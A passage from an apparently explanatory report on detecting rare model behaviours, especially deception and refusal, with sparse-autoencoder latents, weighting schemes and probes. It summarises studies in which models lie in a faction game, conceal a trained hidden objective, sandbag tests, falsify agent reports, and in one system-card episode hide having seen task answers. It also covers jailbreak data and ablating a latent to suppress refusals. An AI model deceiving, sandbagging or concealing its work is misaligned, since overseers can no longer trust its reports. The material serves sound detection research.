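The 2% cut uses rarity much more weakly than IDF does. It removes the most common latents and treats all the others equally, so extreme rarity gives a latent no advantage. IDF's clearest benefit in the matching experiments was suppressing latents that fire on nearly everything, so a cut may provide much of that benefit without favouring latents like C and E.

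The 2% cut applies to tokens and would be far stricter if applied to responses. D fires on 8% of responses, so it would fail that stricter cut. With 500-token responses, it would pass the cut on tokens unless it fired on more than 125 tokens in each response where it appeared.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used contrast scores to compare collections of text. They passed each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, and recorded which latents fired at least once. For each latent, they subtracted the share of texts on which it fired in one collection from the share in the other. They kept up to 200 latents with the largest differences above three percentage points. A language model relabelled these latents and summarised them as hypotheses, and a language model also checked the hypotheses against the texts. In 1,000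 responses, for example, Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which did so most often among the nine other models.

The three-point threshold makes this method unsuitable for finding rare behaviour in unlabelled responses. If a new model deceives users in one response in 1,000 and its predecessor never does, the frequency of even a perfect deception latent would differ by only 0.1 percentage points between the two models. With a labelled set of deceptive responses, the difference could be as high as 100 points.

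For rarer patterns, Jiang and colleagues turned to normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) notes that it tends to give inflated scores to rare pairs of words. The normalised version divides it by the largest value it could take for a pair that occurs together equally often:

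$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), a paper on topic models built from SAEs, uses the same measure, NPMI, to check whether the top words of a topic belong together. The NPMI between deception and each of the five latents is 0.65 for B, 0.50 for E, 0.32 for D, 0.01 for A and −1, the minimum, for C. Normalising moves E below B but not below D. It does not solve the small-count problem, because any two latents that fire on the same single text and nowhere else get the maximum score of 1.

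Jiang and colleagues applied NPMI to pairs of latents and looked for pairs with high scores but unrelated labels. In a test, they planted ten texts, including baseball rules written in slang and Croatian text full of emojis, in a collection of 1,000. The method recovered the planted combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the texts directly, found them unreliably, and its answers depended on the order of the texts. The latent method also worked in a collection of 10,000 texts when between 0.1% and 1% were planted. Deception occurs at the same 0.1% rate in the five-latent example.

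These conditions were favourable because the planted combinations were conspicuous and the researchers recognised the relevant pairs with keywords chosen to match them. A more realistic case used 10,000 examples from the training data of a model called Tulu 3. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts were associated with latents for hope in the answers, which led the researchers to maths answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase and sometimes added it to answers about programming, whereas a standard chat model built on the same base model never did.

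The method has two limitations for safety work. It applies Llama's latents to text that may come from another model, so it can only detect what the text conveys. If a lie leaves no trace in the wording, the latents of the model that told it might still reflect the lie, but Llama's probably wouldn't. Also, only 61,521 of the latents had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the others may be missing because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many harmful features.

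### Comparison with linear probes

A developer who has labels may not need to choose latents at all. A linear probe on dense activations learns a weight for every number in the activation vector, without using an SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that such probes detected harmful requests better than SAE latents did.

The training data consisted of about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some with added jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals). The test data came from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The dense probe scored 0.999 on the new data, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent was clearly worse, even on the training prompts. Probes combining about five to 20 latents came close to the dense probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did noticeably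 worse on the new ones.

This surprised the researchers, who had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new data better than a dense probe. The SAE loses information, which partly explains the result. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data, by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the researchers fine-tuned the SAE on chat data.

The researchers chose latents for the small probes partly by a contrast score, the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts. This unexpectedly exposed a flaw in the data. One of the highest-scoring latents was for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers corrected this and other differences in format before the final comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from the corrections. A developer might find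 a similar flaw in a set of deceptive responses by reading the labels of the top-ranked latents, which is harder to do with a dense probe's weights.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite result. They summed each latent's activations over a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on these binary values. On tasks that included detecting jailbreaks and toxic language, it generally did better than a probe on the model's activations or TF-IDF on the words. The activation probe used only the last token of each text, while the latents covered every token. Smith and colleagues' dense probe also used a token near the end of the prompt, but they chose its position by testing several options. Gallifant and colleagues' classifier used the whole dictionary, so its success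 does not show that a short list of latents would be enough.

The case for latents may be stronger when labels are poor. Smith and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and others in which SAE probes rarely performed best, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. Both conditions are likely with deception. But Smith and colleagues also cite an Apollo Research study that found dense probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* found no clear advantage for latents.

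## Why a latent's firing frequency can mislead

IDF weights a latent only by the share of documents on which it fires. That share is a good guide only if common latents carry little information, if it would be similar in any reasonable collection of documents, and if a latent fires whenever its concept is present. People who read the ranked list also need the labels to be right. Real latents often fail these conditions, and better counting fixes only some of the failures.

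### Common latents with a function

Some latents, called dense latents, are active on more than 10% of tokens, and it was unclear whether they were just a by-product of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's final-layer activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The dense signal therefore seems to come from the model itself.

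Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activation values cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six types:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents track which of a text's main ideas is current.
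- Nullspace latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them affect how confident the model is.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- PCA latents rebuild the direction in which the activations vary most, and have no obvious meaning.

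Interventions on two of these types changed the model's output. Ablating a pair of nullspace latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning it spread its probability over fewer possible next tokens. For context-binding latents, the researchers steered the model towards one member of a pair while it continued a text, and a judge model decided which member's examples the continuation resembled. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering several of these pairs reliably changed the subject in the expected direction. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% with examples from other texts.

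Some frequently firing latents work somewhat like "it", one of the most common English words, which can refer to almost anything but matters a great deal for understanding a particular sentence. IDF would discard these latents. For example, one alphabet latent, for next tokens that begin with C, is active on 14% of tokens. If its firings were independent, it would almost certainly fire somewhere in a 100-token response, so its IDF would be zero to several decimal places.

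Losing dense latents may not matter much in a search for refusal or deception, since none of the six types concerns either. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in one small model, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Changing the background corpus would not help, because dense latents fire often in almost any text. Merging the two latents in a pair would lower their weight further, since the combined latent would fire on even more tokens. A frequency floor would not help either, because it only drops latents that fire too rarely. The information in a dense latent is in when and how strongly it fires, so a developer would do better to compare its average activation on the target set and on other responses.

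### The same latent in different collections

As in the matching experiments, a latent's IDF depends on the background corpus. Suppose that a refusal latent fires on 95% of refusals and on 0.1% of everything else, and that a recipe latent fires on 3% of web pages and ordinary responses but on only 0.1% of responses to harmful prompts. With these invented figures, the IDFs (base 2) are:

| Background corpus | Refusals in it | Refusal latent fires on | IDF of refusal latent | IDF of recipe latent |
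|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot responses | 1% | 1.05% | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Responses to harmful prompts | 80% | 76% | 0.4 | 10.0 |

The refusal latent detects refusals equally well in all three rows. But if a developer collected thousands of harmful prompts to study refusal and then computed IDF on the responses, the refusal latent would rank far below the recipe latent.

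Real test sets can be this lopsided. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 149 prompts inviting insider trading to a version of Llama 70B, and classed most of the responses as refusals. Across those responses, a latent that fired on every refusal would have an IDF below 1, and the original BM25 version of IDF would give it a negative weight.

Firing often on the target set itself counts in a latent's favour, as it did in the earlier ranking of deception latents by number of cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) took a similar approach when searching for latents in models that deliberately underperform on tests. It ranked latents by how often they were among the ten most active across samples, and ranking by average activation gave similar results.

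This failure is the easiest to fix. Counting how often latents fire in the model's ordinary responses gives the refusal latent a high weight, as long as refusals are uncommon there. Merging and frequency floors don't help, because the counts are accurate but come from the wrong collection.

### One concept in several latents

As with Sonnet's "San Francisco" latents, larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. This raises IDF without any change in the model. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 responses are refusals and that one latent fires on all of them and nothing else. Its IDF is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$. If a larger dictionary has ten latents instead, each for refusals on a different subject and each firing on 100 responses, then each has an IDF of

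$$\log\frac{N}{n/10} = \log\frac{N}{n} + \log 10$$

which is 10.0 in base 2. All ten would outrank the original latent, although each finds only a tenth of the refusals. The difference in firing rates has the opposite problem, falling from 100 percentage points for the single latent to 10 for each of the ten.

Gemma's SAE has an alphabet latent for C and a narrower one for tokens that begin with "Cu", which is active on 0.6% of tokens. When IDF is computed over tokens, the narrower latent's IDF is 4.5 higher than the broader one's. Sun and colleagues attribute such narrower versions to feature splitting.

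Split latents can also overlap. If the ten refusal latents all fired on the same 1,000 responses, each would still have an IDF of 6.6, but a score that adds up the weights would count each refusal ten times. Neither IDF nor BM25 adjusts for latents that represent the same concept.

If the developer merges the ten latents by counting a response whenever any of them fires, the document frequency returns to 1,000 and the IDF to 6.6, whether or not the latents overlap. Knowing which latents to merge is harder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used labelled data to find out. They trained probes on a growing number of latents to recognise a word's first letter, a task with a clear right answer. They treated an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of firings that are correct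 with the share of cases found. For the letter L, the probe improved markedly with a second latent, because one fired on words with a lowercase "l" and the other on words with a capital.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a form of splitting that is much harder to notice. One latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary seemed to represent words that start with S, and identified them with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead.

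The researchers had trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to it as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it, so the latent had absorbed part of the more general feature.

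The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. If each has its own latent and both fire with a value of 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, because the sum has length $\sqrt{2}$. Training therefore favours a broad latent that stays off whenever the narrow one is on.

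Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. One broad feature was present in 25% of the training examples, and three narrow features were present in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one narrow feature occurred only alongside the broad one, the broad latent stopped firing on examples that contained both. Its frequency would therefore fall from 25% to 20%, raising its IDF from 2.0 to 2.3. The increase would be larger if more narrow features absorbed parts of the broad one.

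The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents do not fire at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. In dictionaries with more active latents per token, the letter latents missed fewer cases but produced more false alarms. A latent's firing frequency therefore depends partly on this training setting.

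These tests covered only first letters, but refusal could plausibly behave the same way. A general refusal latent might stay off when the model declines to help with explosives, because a latent for explosives has absorbed the refusal direction. The general latent's firing frequency would then understate how often the model refuses, and a developer would probably dismiss the explosives latent as one that only tracks a topic.

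Merging latents corrects for absorption only if the developer finds all the absorbing latents. There may be many of them, and their labels may not mention the concept. A frequency floor could do harm by removing the narrow latents that fire when the concept's main latent fails to. Using a different corpus changes how often the main latent fails but does not prevent the failures.

### Latents that miss their own concept

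Absorption is one reason a latent may not fire on texts that seem to match its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses, whatever their cause. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which the latent fires and asked for ten new texts with the same characteristics. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The method does not use the latent's label, so a poor label cannot lower the score.

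Badly written test texts don't fully explain the misses. In a blind comparison, human judges looked at generated texts that had failed to activate a latent and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples. They said the same of 83% of the real examples the researchers mixed in as a check.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for differences in firing frequency. In one of the largest dictionaries, 82 of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

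IDF gives too much weight to latents that miss some of the texts containing their concept. If a latent fires on a share $s$ of those texts (its sensitivity) and on nothing else, its IDF is too high by $\log(1/s)$. In base 2, the error is only 0.2 at a sensitivity of 0.86, but 2.3 at a sensitivity of 0.2. The typical error is thus small compared with the effect of splitting, and the large errors come from a minority of latents that look clear but miss most of the texts containing their concept.

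A frequency floor would not remove this minority, at least among the latents in the study, because sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06). Merging would help only if other latents fired on the missed texts. A better corpus would not change whether a latent responds to its concept. The most direct remedy is to run the same kind of test on each shortlisted latent before relying on it.

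The rarest latents remain largely untested. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. IDF ranks these latents highest. They also required latents to fire on shortened versions of their examples, which excluded a further 79% of those in the widest dictionaries. The results therefore describe relatively common latents that do not need much context, whereas a latent for deception over a long conversation might be rare and need much more.

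### Latents labelled "deception"

A rarity weight is calculated without labels, but a developer reading the top hundred latents on a list will usually rely on their labels. A latent labeled "deception" because it fires on stories about liars may never fire when the model itself lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used a game with secret factions to test whether models would lie. They gave each model a written history of five rounds in which it was the hidden leader of one faction. In the sixth round, other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably make the model lose, and nothing enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

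The researchers then searched for Gemma 2 SAE latents with labels related to deception and checked whether those latents fired during the lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most cases. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents from an SAE made by Goodfire, most with labels related to deception, concealment or identity. Turning a single deception latent down as far as possible never produced an honest answer, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. One latent, labeled "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie when turned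 up to its maximum, on prompts where it otherwise would not.

This is suggestive evidence from a small pilot study. The researchers had no budget for computing, ran 2 to 30 trials per model, and acknowledge that the results may not apply to other SAEs. They also prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win". A model might represent a lie in a game as playing well, and a lie to a real user differently, so the deception latents could fail to fire in this game but still detect lies elsewhere.

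Other results are more favourable to the labels. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered the same Llama model with Goodfire latents related to deception and role-play. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Average truthfulness was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. These latents can therefore affect whether the model gives true answers, although repeating a misconception is often a mistake rather than a lie. The gap alone does not show whether suppression raised truthfulness or amplification lowered it.

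Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which relevant latents did fire. The model had accidentally come across the correct answers to a task and was hiding this, giving a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Meanwhile, latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. However, the model was also reasoning in writing about how not to raise suspicion, so the latents may have been responding partly to that text. A single episode also doesn't show how often these latents fire during honest work or stay off during other deceptions.

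A better corpus, merging and a frequency floor change the counts, so they can't correct a label. Selecting latents by a contrast score doesn't depend on labels, but the latents it finds may have little to do with deception. When DeLeeuw and colleagues compared Llama's responses to the insider-trading prompts, the latents that best separated illegal trades from refusals included "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These labels describe what a trade looks like, and the latents would presumably fire on legal trades too.

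The LessWrong forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports a similar pattern in a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to pursue a hidden objective. The author compared 3,573 pairs of responses, one concealing the objective and the other admitting it. After a correction for the number of latents tested, 43 of 65,536 latents reportedly fired more strongly on the concealing responses, although one of the five listed as passing misses the stated threshold. Of the two latents that the post describes, one fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model" and the other on praise for the user's question.

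The praise latent also separated the two groups when the original Llama read the same responses, though the difference in activation was about half as large. The latent therefore responds at least partly to the wording, and a polite but honest answer would probably activate it too. The difference disappeared when the author averaged activations over whole conversations, which is another reason to count firings only in the responses.

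Comparing activations on truthful and deceptive responses can also find latents that stop firing during deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and to deceive. The two latents that differed most at layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, while those at layer 32 were active mainly under deceptive ones. Part of the difference may come from the instructions themselves. Still, the silence of latents like those at layer 16 would be a useful warning sign, and a search that ranks the latents active on deceptive responses would miss them.

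Deception may still leave a trace in activations when particular labels fail. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, SAE latents had no clear advantage overall but improved some probes in a setting where deception overlapped with signals about harm. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes to recognise when an AI agent had falsified something. The best probe ranked cases of falsification above other cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.979 out of 1. It caught 57% of falsifications at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash reading transcripts of another model, Gemini, so the probe could detect only what the transcripts revealed.

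## Rare concepts that the dictionary misses

Some concepts have no latent in the dictionary, not even one that misfires or has a misleading label. No weighting can recover them, because IDF and BM25 multiply a latent's activation by a weight, and these concepts have no latent to weight. Similarly, a search engine can't give extra weight to "axolotl" if the word isn't in its index. Contrast scores have the same limit, because they also rank only the latents in the dictionary.

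Several latents may together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York state would together identify New York City. But IDF and BM25 add up the scores of separate latents over a whole document, so a text that mentions Los Angeles and Albany could score the same as one that mentions New York City. Similarly, a model's lie might activate one latent for falsehoods and another for the assistant's replies, but both could also fire when the model honestly corrects a user's mistake.

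### Why training favours common concepts

SAE training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a concept that appears on few tokens hardly affects it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe this with a simple model. On every token where a concept is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. If concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, a latent for it saves an average of

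$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

per token. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals over ten million tokens for a frequent and a rare concept are:

| | Present on 1 token in 1,000 | Present on 1 token in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without a latent | 10,000 | 1 |
| Loss with a latent | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Loss saved | 9,000 | 0.9 |

The latent for the frequent concept reduces the loss 10,000 times as much, so a dictionary with $N$ latents achieves the lowest loss by covering the $N$ most common concepts. Because reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, the latent for the rare concept would reduce the loss equally only if the rare concept's activations were about 95 times as large.

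Even a second latent for the frequent concept can reduce the total loss more than a first latent for the rare one. If the second latent reduced the loss by just 0.01 each time the frequent concept appeared, it would reduce the total by 100 over the same ten million tokens. Michaud and colleagues worry about this for properties that vary along a curve or surface instead of being present or absent, because an SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering them with more latents. In one simulation with a single property of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and in some of their toy examples the extra latents soon stopped helping.

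Rare concepts are also slower to learn. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that because each training step averages over many tokens, the update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its concept appears. If the frequencies of 16,384 concepts follow Zipf's law, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn the slowest part of the dictionary as the fastest. For Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, the ratio is still at least 128 under simplified conditions.

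The BeFOND method rescales the updates to cancel the effect of frequency. On synthetic data with 16,384 known concepts, it detected the rarest quarter more accurately than the standard SAEs in the comparison. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single BeFOND latent for each of 113 classification tasks averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of text. That average doesn't isolate rare concepts, and BeFOND also changes how the SAE computes its activations, so the gain may have little to do with rarity.

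### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how many concepts their Sonnet dictionaries missed. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To test whether frequency explained such gaps, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data and checked whether the concept had its own latent. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens). The dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so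 the largest was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The rule comes from concepts with one-word names and may not hold for behaviours. If it does, whether a dictionary is likely to include a feature for a rare behaviour depends on the SAE's training text and on how many tokens the feature is active for. Suppose a model deceives users in one response in 10,000, and responses are 500 tokens long. If the relevant feature is active on 50 tokens of each deceptive response, its frequency is one token in 100,000, which is common enough for even the smallest Sonnet dictionary. If it is active on only one token each time, its frequency is one in five million, and only the largest dictionary would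 probably include it. These figures assume that the SAE trains on the model's own responses, since web text would contain few, if any, of the model's lies.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for data that meet certain regularity conditions. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers any feature that is sufficiently more common than all the features outside the top $m$ combined. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features the dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and a million latents, this is about a thousand, up to a constant factor. Real dictionaries may recover many more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

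Whether a dictionary includes a concept also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting weights. More training data makes the results more repeatable. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on samples of different sizes and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. A developer who finds no latent for a concept could therefore try a second dictionary.

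### Uncommon tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found a similar imbalance between individual tokens. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, reconstruction error was higher for tokens that are less common in web text. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, which leaves fewer for anything that depends on context.

Their remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the vector for the current token $t$ to the usual sum:

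$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{W}_{lookup}(t)$$

With the table, the latents only have to represent what the context adds. SAEs with the table were as accurate as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. The researchers rated 20 latents from a Top-K SAE for complexity, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table. The table can't represent refusal or deception, which depend on context, but it might free latents for them. Dooms and Wilhelm did not test whether the freed latents covered rarer concepts.

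### Refusal in web text and chat data

The simplest way to make a concept less rare is to train the SAE on text that contains more of it. Kissane and colleagues tested this on refusal in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on activations from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using identical settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They compared how well each SAE captured the refusal direction, calculated as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

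On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE 75%. The gap was much larger for refusal. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than one latent from the chat SAE did. An overall reconstruction score can therefore look reasonable even when the dictionary represents an important concept badly.

The chat SAE's top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. On 100 harmful instructions, ablating its direction prevented refusals slightly more effectively than ablating the refusal direction itself. The Pile SAE's best latent worked less well. It seemed to represent harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect the difference arises because harmful text is fairly common on the web, while harmful instructions are rare.

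The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained with chat data on the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained with the Pile on the chat model. However, these results come from a single small model and one SAE for each combination of text and model version.

In their later work on detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues fine-tuned larger SAEs for Gemma 2 on chat data. This closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe, and training from scratch on chat data did no better. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data made harmful requests more common in that data but made no significant difference to the results. A shortage of examples therefore can't fully explain the gap, at least for this task.

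*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a dictionary of 32,768 latents trained on general text. It had several refusal latents, including ones for apologies, polite hedging and official-sounding language, but none that marked confabulation, where a model makes up an answer. Either the dictionary failed to learn this feature or the model has no single feature for it. Training a dense probe could help a developer decide which. If the probe detected confabulation reliably and no combination of latents did, the dictionary probably failed to learn the feature.

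### Specialised SAEs and tilted loss

Many rare concepts have no ready-made collection like LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small set of examples, retrieve similar texts from a large corpus, and fine-tune an existing SAE on them. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared retrieval using ordinary BM25 on words with dense retrieval, which matches texts by their Contriever vectors.

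Fine-tuning on text selected by either BM25 or dense retrieval gave better physics SAEs than fine-tuning on the full web corpus, judged by how well the language model still predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. Dense retrieval beat BM25, especially on physics questions and answers, whose format differed from that of the papers. Reranking either set of results by a gradient-based estimate of influence helped slightly more. The methods ranked in the same order on toxic text. BM25 matches words, so it may have selected texts that resembled the examples more in wording than in subject.

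Fine-tuning on specialised text still favours the most common concepts in that text. Muhamed and colleagues therefore replaced the average loss with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{L}(t; w) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_w(z_i)}\right)$$

Here $L_w(z_i)$ is the usual SAE loss on example $z_i$ with weights $w$, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In a batch of 1,000 examples where 999 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the tilt has this effect:

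| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the worst example in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.004 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 4.31 | Almost 100% |

A test on a very small model trained on children's stories used a tilt of a billion, so that in effect only the worst example in each batch counted. The errors on rare tokens became smaller and less variable, while the average error rose slightly. In the physics experiments, fine-tuning on retrieved text produced latents that covered more of the rare tokens, and higher tilts increased this further. The tilted latents had more accurate written explanations but were broader, which makes them better for detection than for precise control. The method may work less well on messy data, because garbled text alone can give an example a high loss.

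The main practical test, which did not use the tilted loss, involved a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. Its training data had only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers ablated gender-related latents and measured accuracy on the worst-classified of four groups (male and female professors and nurses), which was 24.4% before the ablation. They also repeated the test with only an eighth of the general SAE's latents, to imitate a dictionary with many missing concepts.

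| Worst-group accuracy after ablation | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialised SAE's advantage with the full dictionary, but the advantage remained large with the reduced dictionary. Fine-tuning therefore seems most useful when latents are missing. Gender is not a rare concept, however, and these are best-case figures because the researchers used balanced, labelled data to decide which latents to ablate and how many.

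Muhamed and colleagues suggest using their method to detect deception but did not test this. Retrieving training text from the model's own responses seems more promising than retrieving it from the web, because an SAE trained on web text might only learn finer distinctions between texts about lying.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) takes specialisation further and argues for training SAEs on one domain from the start. It reports that latents from SAEs trained on medical text were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs. But the developer has to know the domain in advance.

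### Choosing an SAE for safety concepts

A developer can also train several SAEs and keep the one with the most useful latents, but explaining all their latents is expensive. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of useful latents before explaining them. They take queries about politics, pornography, violence or terrorism, and have a language model rewrite each one to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. For each latent, they then calculate the share of pairs in which it fires on the original but not on the rewrite.

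They derive two scores for the whole SAE from these shares. $L_{0,t}$ is the number of latents whose share exceeds a threshold $t$, here 0.25. ICDF is the average share across all latents and is unrelated to IDF. The table shows the results for Top-K SAEs with 20,480 latents, trained on the output of one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | $L_{0,0.25}$ | ICDF | Safety latents found |
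|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 0.042 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 0.117 | 1,160 |
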